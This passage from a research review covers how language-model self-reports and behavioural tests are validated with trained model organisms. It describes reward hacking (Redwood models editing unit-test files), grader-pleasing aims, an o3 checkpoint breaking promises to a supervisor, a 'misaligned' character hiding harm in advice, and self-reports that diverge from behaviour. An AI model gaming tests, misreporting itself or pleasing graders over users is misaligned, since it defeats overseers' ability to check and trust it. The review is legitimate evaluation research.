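Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices, 50 for each buyer. They estimated the learned weights from another 5,000 choices and averaged ten reports per buyer. They then trained the models further on 50 examples of correct reports for half of the buyers and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
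|---|---|---|
| Trained model's choices with target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Trained model's reports with its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Unmodified model's reports with the trained model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports with choices after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is the manipulation check, which both models passed. The second row shows moderate agreement between the reported weights and the weights behind the choices. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights behind the choices, so a single reported weight could easily be far off. The third row rules out the explanation that the models guessed what most buyers want. Unmodified models could make the same guesses, but their reports were almost unrelated to the trained models' choices.

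The improvement in the last row is larger than it looks. In the second round, Plunkett and colleagues used the target weights as the correct answers, and those weights correlate only 0.84 and 0.87 with the choices. A model that learned to state every target weight exactly would score no higher than that.

The second round also helped with preferences that nobody had trained. The researchers introduced 100 new buyers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and the models had to rely on their own assumptions about what each would want. The correlation between reports and choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging for using self-reports on ordinary models. However, common sense could produce both the choices and the reports, so their agreement doesn't show that the models know anything special about themselves.

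People do about as well on a similar task. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, and then to state how much weight they had given each of nine attributes. The average correlation between the stated weights and those fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices were less accurate about the weights than the person was, which suggests that people don't just infer their preferences from what they chose. The human figures aren't strictly comparable with the models', partly because about half the people in the home studies based their choices on a single attribute and only had to name it.

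These weights are not values in the sense that value instruments use. A preference for high ceilings that appears only when the model plays Macbeth doesn't hold across situations, and it belongs to the character as much as to the model. Still, the experiment is unusually good evidence about self-reports, because a model can't guess a random weight on ceiling height, whereas it can give the approved answer about honesty whatever it was trained to do.

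### Preferences that appear in choices before reports

A model can learn a preference well and still report it badly. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family. They called the correlation between choices and targets *decision performance*, and the correlation between choices and reports *faithfulness*. A faithful report describes how the model chooses, even if training failed to produce the intended preference.

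All five model sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Only the largest showed signs of reporting its new preferences accurately. When the researchers adjusted its training settings and followed it over time, the choices improved long before the reports did:

| Point in training | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
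| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The training data contained no requests for a report at either point. A researcher would conclude that a questionnaire hardly works if they tested it on the first version, but that it works well if they tested it on the second. Both versions would have passed a manipulation check based on choices. The success rate of a self-report measure can therefore depend on how long the model was trained, as well as on the questions.

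The 0.83 is also close to a best case, because Atkinson and colleagues tried fifteen combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness. Some versions of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model had decision performance of at least 0.9 and faithfulness of at least 0.8. All the other versions with decision performance that high had faithfulness of 0.3 or less. In these models, the reports either improved at the same time as the choices or stayed poor.

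The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had clearly negative faithfulness, meaning they tended to report disliking the attributes that they favoured in their choices. Leftover common sense can't explain this, because random targets should be unrelated to common sense, not opposed to it. Atkinson and colleagues don't have a firm explanation, but they suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use it. They base this on experiments with the 14-billion-parameter model, which processes text through a stack of 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

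Letting the model reason in writing before it answered also helped. The 32-billion-parameter model then gave fairly faithful reports throughout training, even early on, when its immediate answers were poor. Perhaps it can try out a few choices in its reasoning before it reports. The researchers evaluated only one training run this way, but questionnaire makers could easily test the method.

### Locating an error

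When the reports don't match the targets, the choices usually show whether the training or the questionnaire failed.

| Choices match targets? | Reports match choices? | Reports match targets? | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | No | The report |
| No | Yes | No | The training |
| No | No | Yes | The model describes the preference but doesn't act on it, or the choice test misses it |

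The Qwen3 model at step 1,000 belongs in the second row. For the third row, suppose the trainers wanted Macbeth to like small flats, but the model kept choosing large ones and reported a preference for them. The report is accurate, but a researcher who hadn't seen the choices would wrongly conclude that the questionnaire had failed. The fourth row includes the AI clerk that quoted the rules of its charter word for word and then assigned the cheapest crew.

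This method of diagnosis assumes that the choices accurately reflect the preference, but they may not. The regression assumes that the model adds up weighted attributes, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of people chose this way. The rest used shortcuts, such as looking at one attribute and ignoring the others. The researchers therefore fitted several possible methods of choosing to each person's choices. They think earlier studies, which assumed that everyone adds up weights, probably misrepresented how well people know their own minds.

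The regression can also find weights only for the attributes it includes. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of ordinary models, found that a hotel's position in the list affected the models' choices, although the models almost never gave it as a reason. An analysis that left out list position would have missed that influence. Plunkett and colleagues' random design makes such gaps less likely, because the trainers know every attribute that was supposed to matter. When choices match the targets at 0.84 or better, the simple sum must be a fair description of how the model decides.

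Atkinson and colleagues estimated five weights from 16 choices per buyer, so the estimates also contain sampling error. To get more information from each choice, they used the probability that the model assigned to each option instead of only its final answer, which doesn't distinguish a model that is 98% sure from one that is 52% sure. Errors in the estimated weights lower their correlation with the self-reports, so some of what looks like poor self-knowledge may be noise in the estimates.

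### Models that describe their appetite for risk

The idea of training a preference through choices and then asking the model about it came from Betley, Bao and colleagues, who published *Tell me about yourself* in early 2025. They trained each model on examples that always chose the risky option or always chose the safe one, without labelling the options as risky or safe. When asked how they approach a choice between two lotteries, models trained on the risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. Willingness to take risks is closer to a value than a liking for high ceilings is, because it can affect many kinds of decision.

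Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with a small open model, Gemma 2 9B. They asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, how it thought it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries, and how it would rate itself from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). Every answer in the test set matched the training. Models trained to write insecure code described that habit correctly in 82% to 85% of answers. Models trained to trick someone into using a secret word gave answers that matched their training only 56% to 72% of the time.

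The perfect score comes from a much easier task than GPT-4o's 0.54. The model only has to report which of two directions its preference takes, which random guessing would get right half the time. It doesn't have to state how strong the preference is or compare it with others. A questionnaire that perfectly separates risk-loving models from cautious ones might still be unable to rank two risk-loving models.

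Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices mostly amounted to adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. When they trained such a vector directly and added it to an unmodified model, it produced both the choices and the matching self-description. The words most closely associated with the "safe" vector included "cautious" and "lowering", along with words for "reduce" in several other languages. Choices and reports may agree because the model already had a general representation of risk or caution, and the training strengthened something that affects both.

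But choices and reports don't always move together. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, made steering vectors from several kinds of material and added them to four open models. They measured behaviour with two gambling games (one with cards, one with an inflating balloon) and self-reports with two questionnaires. They counted an effect only if it differed from that of random vectors by more than 3.5 standard deviations.

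Vectors derived from descriptions of a risk-loving person passed this threshold in none of 40 behavioural tests and in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests. Vectors derived from the model's own riskier and safer moves in a game mainly affected behaviour, with a median effect of 42.1, compared with 1.8 on the questionnaires. By combining one vector of each kind and reversing one of them, the researchers could often produce a model whose self-reported risk-taking rose while its actual risk-taking fell, or the reverse.

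The vectors from a model's own moves kept just 7% of their strength in the other game, so they probably changed a narrow habit, such as turning over more cards. That shouldn't much affect answers to a questionnaire about general risk-taking. The failure of the trait descriptions is more worrying, because the models' questionnaire answers showed a taste for risk but their gambling didn't change. This is close to a false positive, and it could occur in any organism that learned its value from descriptions of character. Betley and colleagues trained on choices in many different scenarios, which may be why their training changed both behaviour and reports.

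### Accurate reports and introspection

It is tempting to conclude that a model which reports its weights accurately has looked inward and observed how it decides. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that this doesn't follow. They set two conditions for introspection:

1. The report must depend on something inside the model that can't be recovered from the prompt alone.
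2. The model must form a representation of its own internal state or process, and the report must come from that representation.

They call *Self-Interpretability* the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind and accept that it does well on the first condition, because nothing in the prompt reveals Macbeth's random weights and unmodified models can't guess them. Whether it meets the second condition remains unresolved. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the model a fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes noise", just as other training taught it the capital of France. When asked for the weights, the model could recall this fact without examining how it makes the decision.

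Plunkett and colleagues made the same point about their own results. Morris and Plunkett (2025), who both worked on that study, named the problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It occurs when an intervention changes a model's internal state and also leads to an accurate report about that state, but the report doesn't depend on the state. Morris and Plunkett noted that Betley and colleagues had raised the same possibility, that the training might separately cause both the risky choices and the description.

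The steering results can support either side. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey takes the finding that one vector produces both the choices and the self-description as a sign of some introspection. But the vector could also make the word "risky" more probable in any answer, whether or not the model represents anything about itself. Singh and colleagues similarly describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold, which would be reliable but wouldn't involve any self-examination.

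Atkinson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that accurate reports can use the same internal mechanisms as choices. They trained 32 pairs of small additions to the Qwen3 model, each pair on one new buyer. In each pair, one was added to the version of the model that reports badly and the other to the version that reports well. They then estimated how much every part of each addition contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the patterns for the two tasks was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Among the accurate reporters, both tasks depended most on layer 38. Among the others, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49.

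This makes it less likely that the accurate models store separate facts for making choices and for reporting their preferences. It doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' second condition, since two tasks can draw on the same stored preference without either representing the other. The groups also overlapped a good deal, so the measure can't yet be used to judge whether a particular model's report is trustworthy.

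Most of this dispute doesn't matter for a value questionnaire, which is accurate if its scores match what the model favours, however the model arrives at its answers. Similarly, when a vegetarian tells a host that she doesn't eat meat, the host needs her answer to be correct, whether she remembered it or observed her own choices. That distinction does matter for theories of introspection.

How a self-report is produced matters when circumstances change. A vegetarian who started eating fish last month will describe her diet wrongly if she answers from habit. Similarly, Morris and Plunkett argue that a model's stored belief, such as "I am risk-seeking", may be wrong in a kind of situation that its training never covered, whereas a report that depends on the decision process itself could remain accurate. Further training could also change the stored belief and the behaviour by different amounts.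 This may explain why the small GPT-4.1 model rated itself as much less harmful after realignment while behaving almost as badly as before.

### Numerical ratings of a passing state

The accuracy of weights for flats and refrigerators may not extend to other numbers that models give about themselves. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied ratings of mood and attention in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each model and, after each reply, asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared the rating with a probe, a measurement of the model's activations that separates, for example, happy from sad replies. Unlike a target weight, a probe is not a known truth, but steering a model along each probe usually changed its writing in the expected way, so the probes captured something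 relevant.

The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Even where the two were significantly related in the expected direction, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. When the researchers took the probe measurement after the question, just before the model answered, it explained 13.6%. Asking the question had moved the measured state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far, so the shift wasn't due to the emotional subject. The later measurement may also overstate how closely the ratings track the state, because the model is already preparing its number by then.

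This problem is probably less serious for values than for moods. A value should still be there when someone asks about it, and the trained weights did carry over from choices to self-reports. Martorell and Bianchi's other main finding is harder to dismiss. The rating matched the probe for its own state better than it matched the probes for the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A rating of happiness could follow the model's level of interest more closely than its happiness. The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model. Larger models were somewhat better at separating themselves from the user, but their ratings were no more specific to the state in question.

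The models rated one thing at a time, as in the dark-trait questionnaires. Plunkett and colleagues instead asked for five weights in a single answer and scored them against five known targets, so a model that gave every attribute a similar number would have scored badly.

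## Behavioural tests on models with known aims

Researchers have also tried several behavioural tests on models whose aims they already knew, and the tests usually detected those aims. When a test failed, the researchers tended to attribute the failure to the model, an explanation that is hard to check.

### Conversations written and scored by models

Bloom is an open-source tool that turns a description of a behaviour into a test for it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in December 2025. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe how language models build and run the test in four stages:

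1. **Understanding.** A model reads the researcher's description and any example transcripts, then writes an account of what the test should measure and how the behaviour might show itself.
2. **Ideation.** It invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user, and any software tools the scenario needs, and adapts to the replies as it tries to bring out the behaviour. Each conversation is one rollout.
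4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores every transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

The main result is the elicitation rate, which is the share of rollouts that score 7 or more.

Gupta and colleagues checked the tool on ten organisms, which they made by giving Claude models a system prompt that described a quirk. Some quirks, such as concern for animal welfare and deference to users, are close to values. Others are matters of style, such as growing more excitable as a conversation goes on. The researchers hid the prompt from the models that ran and judged the scenarios. They compared each organism with a copy of the same model without the prompt, using 50 rollouts for each, and repeated the procedure three times.

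Bloom distinguished the organism from the unprompted model for nine of the ten quirks. Anthropic's announcement gives approximate rates. The unprompted model almost never treated objects as if they had moral worth, while the organism did so in about 70% of rollouts. The rate of deference to users was about zero for the unprompted model and about 44% for the organism. The exception was self-promotion, where the rate with example transcripts was about 65% for the unprompted model and 57% for the organism. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the unprompted model already promoted itself about as often as the organism, so there was no difference for Bloom to detect.

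Ten cases is a small sample, and nine successes give an approximate 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.98 for the success rate. If there was no difference in the tenth case, the count becomes nine out of nine and the interval runs from 0.70 to 1. That explanation is plausible because people read the transcripts instead of relying on the judge, but a review prompted by a failure can only improve the count. The researchers had also tried to prevent this problem by replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 3.7 wherever they knew that Sonnet 4 already had the quirk.

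Several features of the design made the test easier to pass. The researchers used the same description of a quirk to instruct the organism and to tell Bloom what to look for. The comparison model had no special prompt, whereas a matched control would have had one of similar length about something irrelevant. Each organism took only the test for its own quirk, so the results can't show whether the flattery test would also flag an organism that cultivates emotional bonds with users, which is a similar behaviour.

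Separating two models over many rollouts is also easier than reaching a verdict from a few. In one set of rollouts, the organism with the "contextual optimism" quirk scored 7 or more only 24% of the time and 3 or less 60% of the time, despite explicit instructions to show the quirk. Someone who had a single conversation with it would probably not have noticed the quirk.

The result also depends on which model runs the scenarios. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 write scenarios for three quirks and then had four models run them. With most of these models, the organism meant to grow more excitable scored about six points higher than its unprompted counterpart on the ten-point scale. When GPT-5 ran the same scenarios, the gap was about one point. The organism and the judge hadn't changed, so the smaller gap came from how GPT-5 conducted the conversations. Researchers who report Bloom's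 sensitivity should therefore name the model that played the user.

The results also depend on which model judges the transcripts. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of eleven judge models. Opus 4.1 agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reached only 0.47 and 0.23. The comparison favours the Claude models somewhat, because the developers had refined the judge's instructions by studying Claude models' mistakes. With so few transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. Even perfect agreement would show only that the judge scores transcripts as people do. In the GPT-5 experiment, Opus 4.1 was the judge throughout, and the test still nearly missed the quirk because the conversations didn't bring it out.

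Rankings of models are steadier than the rates. Gupta and colleagues studied how far four Claude models favour themselves when they are supposed to judge neutrally. They varied the number of example transcripts, the length of the conversation and how much the evaluating model reasoned, then measured the agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. $W$ was 0.66 for the number of examples and 0.63 for length, but only 0.38 for the amount of reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every configuration, while the order of the other three changed a good deal.

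### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Scenarios like Bloom's can't distinguish between two aims that lead to the same behaviour. A model that wants to do what its developers intend will write honest, working code, and so will a model that only wants to please its grader, if the grader rewards such code. Santos-Grueiro's argument describes this situation, where two sets of values fit every test result. Højmark and colleagues try to tell such aims apart by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader wants and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. They define reward-seeking as how much behaviour depends on those beliefs.

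The researchers could have stated the grader's wishes in a prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model that read about a conflict between graders and users sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice. The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning. The documents describe what somebody rewards or prefers but never show an AI acting on it, since a model could otherwise just copy the behaviour.

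The researchers made three organisms from gpt-oss-120b. For each one, they put the model in simulated workspaces where users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted incompatible things, and instructed it to satisfy one of the three. They kept the transcripts in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to present the wish to please that party as its own, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on the result. To check that the training had implanted the intended aim, they asked each organism whom it tries to please and observed its choices in 54 new workspaces.

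| Organism's target | Names its target when asked | Acts for its target in new workspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 99% | 67% |
| Users | 82% | 72% |
| OpenAI leadership | 94% | 70% |

Højmark and colleagues based the beliefs on trivial questions of programming style, such as whether to build a list in Python with a list comprehension (a compact expression) or a longer for-loop, whether to enclose text in single or double quotation marks, and how to handle errors. A model has little reason of its own to care about these choices, so a change of style should show whose wishes it is following. The researchers also added a fourth party, a fictional European Union law on programming style, which they expected to have little influence.

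The early version of the measure in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary on OpenAI's research blog (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), changed beliefs about one party at a time. It failed because the organisms reacted about equally whichever party the documents described. Their written reasoning showed why. After reading that EU law requires comprehensions, the leadership organism reasoned that "OpenAI leadership cares deeply about meeting the requirements of EU digital law", and wrote comprehensions to please the leadership. It had the aim the researchers had trained, but it had inferred the leadership's wishes from another party's. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It needn't be a mistake, because a model that serves users might sensibly assume that users like the kind of code that graders reward. Højmark and colleagues also mention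 a simpler possibility, that thousands of documents about comprehensions may just bring comprehensions to mind.

The fix is to train two copies of the model on documents that give the grader and users opposite preferences. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. A model that serves users then has no reason to assume that they share the grader's preference. Familiarity with comprehensions can't explain a difference between the copies either, because both copies' documents cover the two styles equally.

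Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be the share of programs with feature $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and another party $D$ prefers the alternative. The measure is the difference in log-odds between the copies,

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R(G_f, D_{\neg f})}{1-R(G_f, D_{\neg f})} - \ln\frac{R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}{1-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Suppose that each copy writes 300 programs, and that comprehensions appear in 270 of them when the grader wants comprehensions but in only 60 when users do. The plain difference is 90% minus 20%, or 70 percentage points. For the log-odds, Højmark and colleagues add one to each count so that a rate of 0% or 100% doesn't produce an infinite number. This gives

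$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{271}{31} - \ln\frac{61}{241} \approx 2.17 - (-1.37) = 3.54,$$

which means that the odds of a comprehension are about 35 times as high when the grader is the one who wants it. If the model liked comprehensions for its own reasons and ignored both parties, it would use them equally often in both copies and the gap would be zero.

Log-odds are useful because some models already use one style nearly all the time. A model that writes comprehensions 95% of the time can't increase its rate by more than five percentage points, however strong its tendency to please. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 95% to 99% is as large as a rise from 50% to 84%.

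The redesigned measure succeeded with all three organisms on a set of 100 short programming tasks. The grader organism used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted loops than when these preferences were reversed. The results for quotation marks and error handling also correctly identified whose preferences each organism followed. With only three organisms tested, the 95% interval for the true success rate extends down to 44%.

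Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the results became reliable. The organisms' failure on the early version led to the new one, so their success on the new version isn't a fully independent test of it. The researchers add that if the measure found nothing in an unfamiliar model, they couldn't tell whether the model lacked the tendency or the recipe didn't suit it.

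The measurement also changes the model. The organisms acted for their target in about 70% of workspaces before the document training and in 37% to 46% afterwards, which was still roughly three times the rate for either of the other parties. If an aim was weak to begin with, the procedure might weaken it too much for the measure to detect.

### The organism that failed the test

Højmark and colleagues repeated the measurement on three longer evaluations: the coding assignment with the promise to a supervisor, one that combines programming with a moral dilemma, and a set of realistic programming exercises. The measure was again correct for the grader and leadership organisms. For the user organism, it showed a slight preference for the grader over users on all three evaluations. The average log-odds gaps were between −0.1 and −0.5, but they should have been clearly positive.

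The researchers attribute this to the organism, not the measure. They say the original gpt-oss-120b already leans towards the grader, so the training had to work against that tendency. Earlier versions of the user organism often reasoned that OpenAI's policies rank above a user's requests. The final version was the least firmly trained of the three, and in preliminary experiments the preference for the grader shrank as the training became longer and more varied.

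If researchers can blame the organism whenever a measure fails, no result can count against the measure. A manipulation check is meant to prevent this by establishing beforehand which organisms are good enough, and here it gives only weak support for blaming the user organism. That organism scored lowest of the three when asked about its aims, at 82%, but it acted for its target in 72% of new workspaces, the highest of the three rates. With 54 workspaces each, the rates are too close to rank the organisms, but they provide no evidence that the user organism was the worst. The measure under test is itself behavioural, so the check on behaviour is more relevant. Højmark and colleagues conclude from the two checks together that all three organisms had learned their targets.

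The evidence that the original model leans towards the grader is partly circular, because the researchers found this lean with the same measure. If the documents about the grader were more convincing or easier to remember, that could explain both results, because the measure would overstate every model's lean towards the grader, even that of a model that cared more about users. There is some sign that these documents were easier to remember. When the researchers asked the original model which party preferred which style, it recalled the grader's preference at least 93% of the time, but its recall for other parties was sometimes as low as 78%. The researchers accept that differences between the documents could favour one party.

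Other evidence supports their explanation. The reasoning about OpenAI's policies appeared in the organisms' own words, not in the measure. More importantly, training the user organism moved the gap towards users on all four evaluations, compared with the original model. A flaw in the documents should affect both models about equally, so it can't easily explain this shift. If the gap had stayed the same or moved towards the grader, a pre-existing lean could not have explained the measure's failure.

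So the measure has passed a fair test as a way of comparing versions of one model. There is less support for using it to make absolute statements, such as "this model puts its grader above its users". On the fairest count, it identified the right party in nine of the twelve combinations of organism and evaluation, where guessing among four parties would average three. That count includes the user organism, since it passed the check on its behaviour. To defend the explanation properly, the researchers could train a stronger user organism and state in advance how large its gap should be on the evaluations where this one failed.

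### Models that learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tried the measure on two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where the reward depended only on passing unit tests, which are automatic checks of a program's output. The models learned to cheat by editing the files that contained the tests. If this made them care more about what graders reward, the gap in the grader's favour should be larger in them than in the models Redwood started with.

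| Model | Average gap before cheating was trained | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The gaps are differences in how often the models used comprehensions on the short tasks, averaged over comparisons of the grader with users, leadership and EU law. The gap usually grew on the other evaluations too, but Kimi K2.5 was an exception on the task that involves a promise. It hardly ever used one of the error-handling styles on that task, whichever party wanted it, so the estimates were very uncertain.

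This is better evidence than the success on the researchers' own organisms for two reasons. First, the researchers reused their documents and training settings without adjusting them for the new models. Second, the cheating models had never trained on examples of pleasing a named party, so the measure couldn't be detecting a habit of talking about graders that the researchers had trained into them. Redwood's staff thought gpt-oss-120b had taken to cheating more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5, which matches the relative sizes of the increases. With only two models, though, the order would match by chance half the time.

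The researchers knew that these models cheated, but not why. A model can learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without acquiring a general aim of pleasing graders. The experiment is therefore closer to a known-groups comparison, like testing churchgoers on an attitude scale, than to the recovery of an implanted aim. It also lacks a matched control. A copy trained by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was impossible would have shown whether the gap grew because of the cheating or because of reinforcement learning in general.

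Reinforcement learning in general may well have this effect, judging from results on OpenAI's o3. Højmark and colleagues measured four checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew against each of the other three parties, while comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less. They then replaced questions of style with a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. A late checkpoint broke its promise to the supervisor 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and a leadership that wants honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents described the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Nobody implanted an aim in o3, so there is no correct answer to check these numbers against, but they do compare versions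 of one model, and the measure has worked best in such comparisons.

### Choices between traits

Højmark and colleagues looked for one aim among four candidates, whereas Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, wanted to describe everything that changes when a model acquires a new character. They trained three small open models to adopt each of eleven characters. Most are personalities such as "sarcastic" or "poetic", but three are closer to values: a "loving" character, one that puts human flourishing first, and a "misaligned" one that hides harm in seemingly helpful advice.

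The researchers thought self-reports unreliable, so they devised a measure based on the model's behaviour. A system prompt offers the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answers an ordinary user's request, and another language model judges which trait the answer shows. After 25,000 answers, each trait has been in about 330 comparisons, and the researchers convert the results into Elo ratings. They compare the ratings from before and after the character training to see which changed most.

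In Llama 3.1 8B, the loving character and the one devoted to human flourishing both made the model less likely to choose traits such as arrogance. The loving version became more gentle and contemplative, while the flourishing version put more weight on ethics and was less inclined to flatter. The misaligned version became more argumentative and less remorseful. The measure can therefore distinguish two fairly similar characters, which the dark-trait questionnaire mostly failed to do. But Maiya and colleagues judged the results by whether they looked intuitive. With 150 traits to choose from, a few that suit the character are likely to turn up among the largest changes. A stricter test would have been to list, before training the models, the traits that ought to rise, and then count how many did.

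Maiya and colleagues also compared the three models with one another. Before training, the rankings of traits had an average correlation of 0.44 between models. After the models had learned the loving character, the correlation was 0.87. A working measure should show this kind of rise when different models acquire the same character. However, all three learned it by imitating answers from one teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, so they may have picked up its style along with the character. GLM-4.5-Air was also the judge, and may have more readily recognised traits expressed in its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that judging with models may introduce bias and circularity.

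A further experiment tested whether the character lasts. The original model answered a question in its usual style, then the trained model took over the conversation and the user asked it to "Tell me more". A small classifier had to identify which of the eleven characters the model had from the new answer. The classifier's F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right, was 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B and 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For models that had only imitated the teacher, without training on their own reflections and conversations, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen.

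These are high scores for a choice among eleven characters, but the classifier was trained on earlier answers from models with the same characters. It works as a manipulation check because it shows that the character persists when the conversation encourages different behaviour. It wouldn't work as a measure of an unfamiliar model's values, since it would have to assign that model to one of the eleven characters.

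### Measuring a model again after changing its preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offer a model two possible states of the world and ask which it would prefer. One of the outcomes in their collection is "You receive a kayak", and another is a 10% fall in global poverty. They put each pair to the model in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. From many such answers they estimate how much the model values each outcome. The estimate for outcome $x$ has an average $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers, and the model prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

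$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Most of the study describes the preferences of ordinary models, but in one experiment Mazeika and colleagues chose the preferences themselves. They simulated a citizens' assembly, in which a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, played six Americans with profiles from census data and voted on every question. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the votes. If a share $p$ of the citizens chose option A, the training minimised

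$$L = -p\log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B),$$

so that a four-to-two vote taught the model to choose A about two thirds of the time, not always.

On questions kept out of the training, the model agreed with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time before training and 90.6% afterwards, so training removed about two thirds of the disagreement. The measure clearly responds when someone changes the model's preferences. The researchers also know exactly what result it should have given, which is rare in this field.

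The test is still fairly easy. The full set had 12,746 questions about only 373 outcomes, so an average outcome appeared in 68 of them, and the researchers used 80% of the questions for training. A model that had learned how the assembly ranks a kayak against dozens of other things could work out most of the remaining comparisons. The test questions also had the same format as the training questions. Mazeika and colleagues say their method mainly measures stated preferences, since the model picks an outcome in its answer and never has to bring one about. In that respect the experiment is closer to Nie and colleagues' training on survey answers than to Bloom.

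In one test that goes beyond the format of the training, Mazeika and colleagues measure how far a model's answers to open-ended questions favour the outcomes it values most. This figure fell from 36.6% to 30.0% after the training, which they regard as mostly preserved. The drop could mean that the new preferences guide the model's free answers a little less than the old ones did. That would be expected if the training mainly changed its multiple-choice answers. To test how far the new preferences extend, researchers could leave some outcomes out of the training and then give the model tasks in which it could bring them about.

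## How small a change tests can detect, and how often they raise false alarms

Most of the implants described so far were strong, and few of the studies checked how much a score varies when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, addressed both problems by training models on harmful material at many doses and testing every model twice.

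The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly. Every training set had the same 6,000 medical questions. A share of the answers, called the dose, gave subtly harmful advice, and the rest gave correct advice. Kaplan trained Qwen at eleven doses from 0% to 100% and Llama at four. The 0% model is the matched control, since it had the same questions and the same amount of training.

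The main test, which was unrelated to medicine, measured whether a model would take options that expand its own resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs, which Kaplan calls self-interest. It used 30 basic questions, or stems, each in six paraphrases. Another 30 stems tested whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and a third set contained 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A separate language model labelled the replies. Only a clear answer counted as aligned, so hedging about taking extra resources scored the same as taking them. Drift is the change in the share of aligned replies, in percentage points, and is negative when a model becomes less aligned than the control.

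### Testing the same model twice

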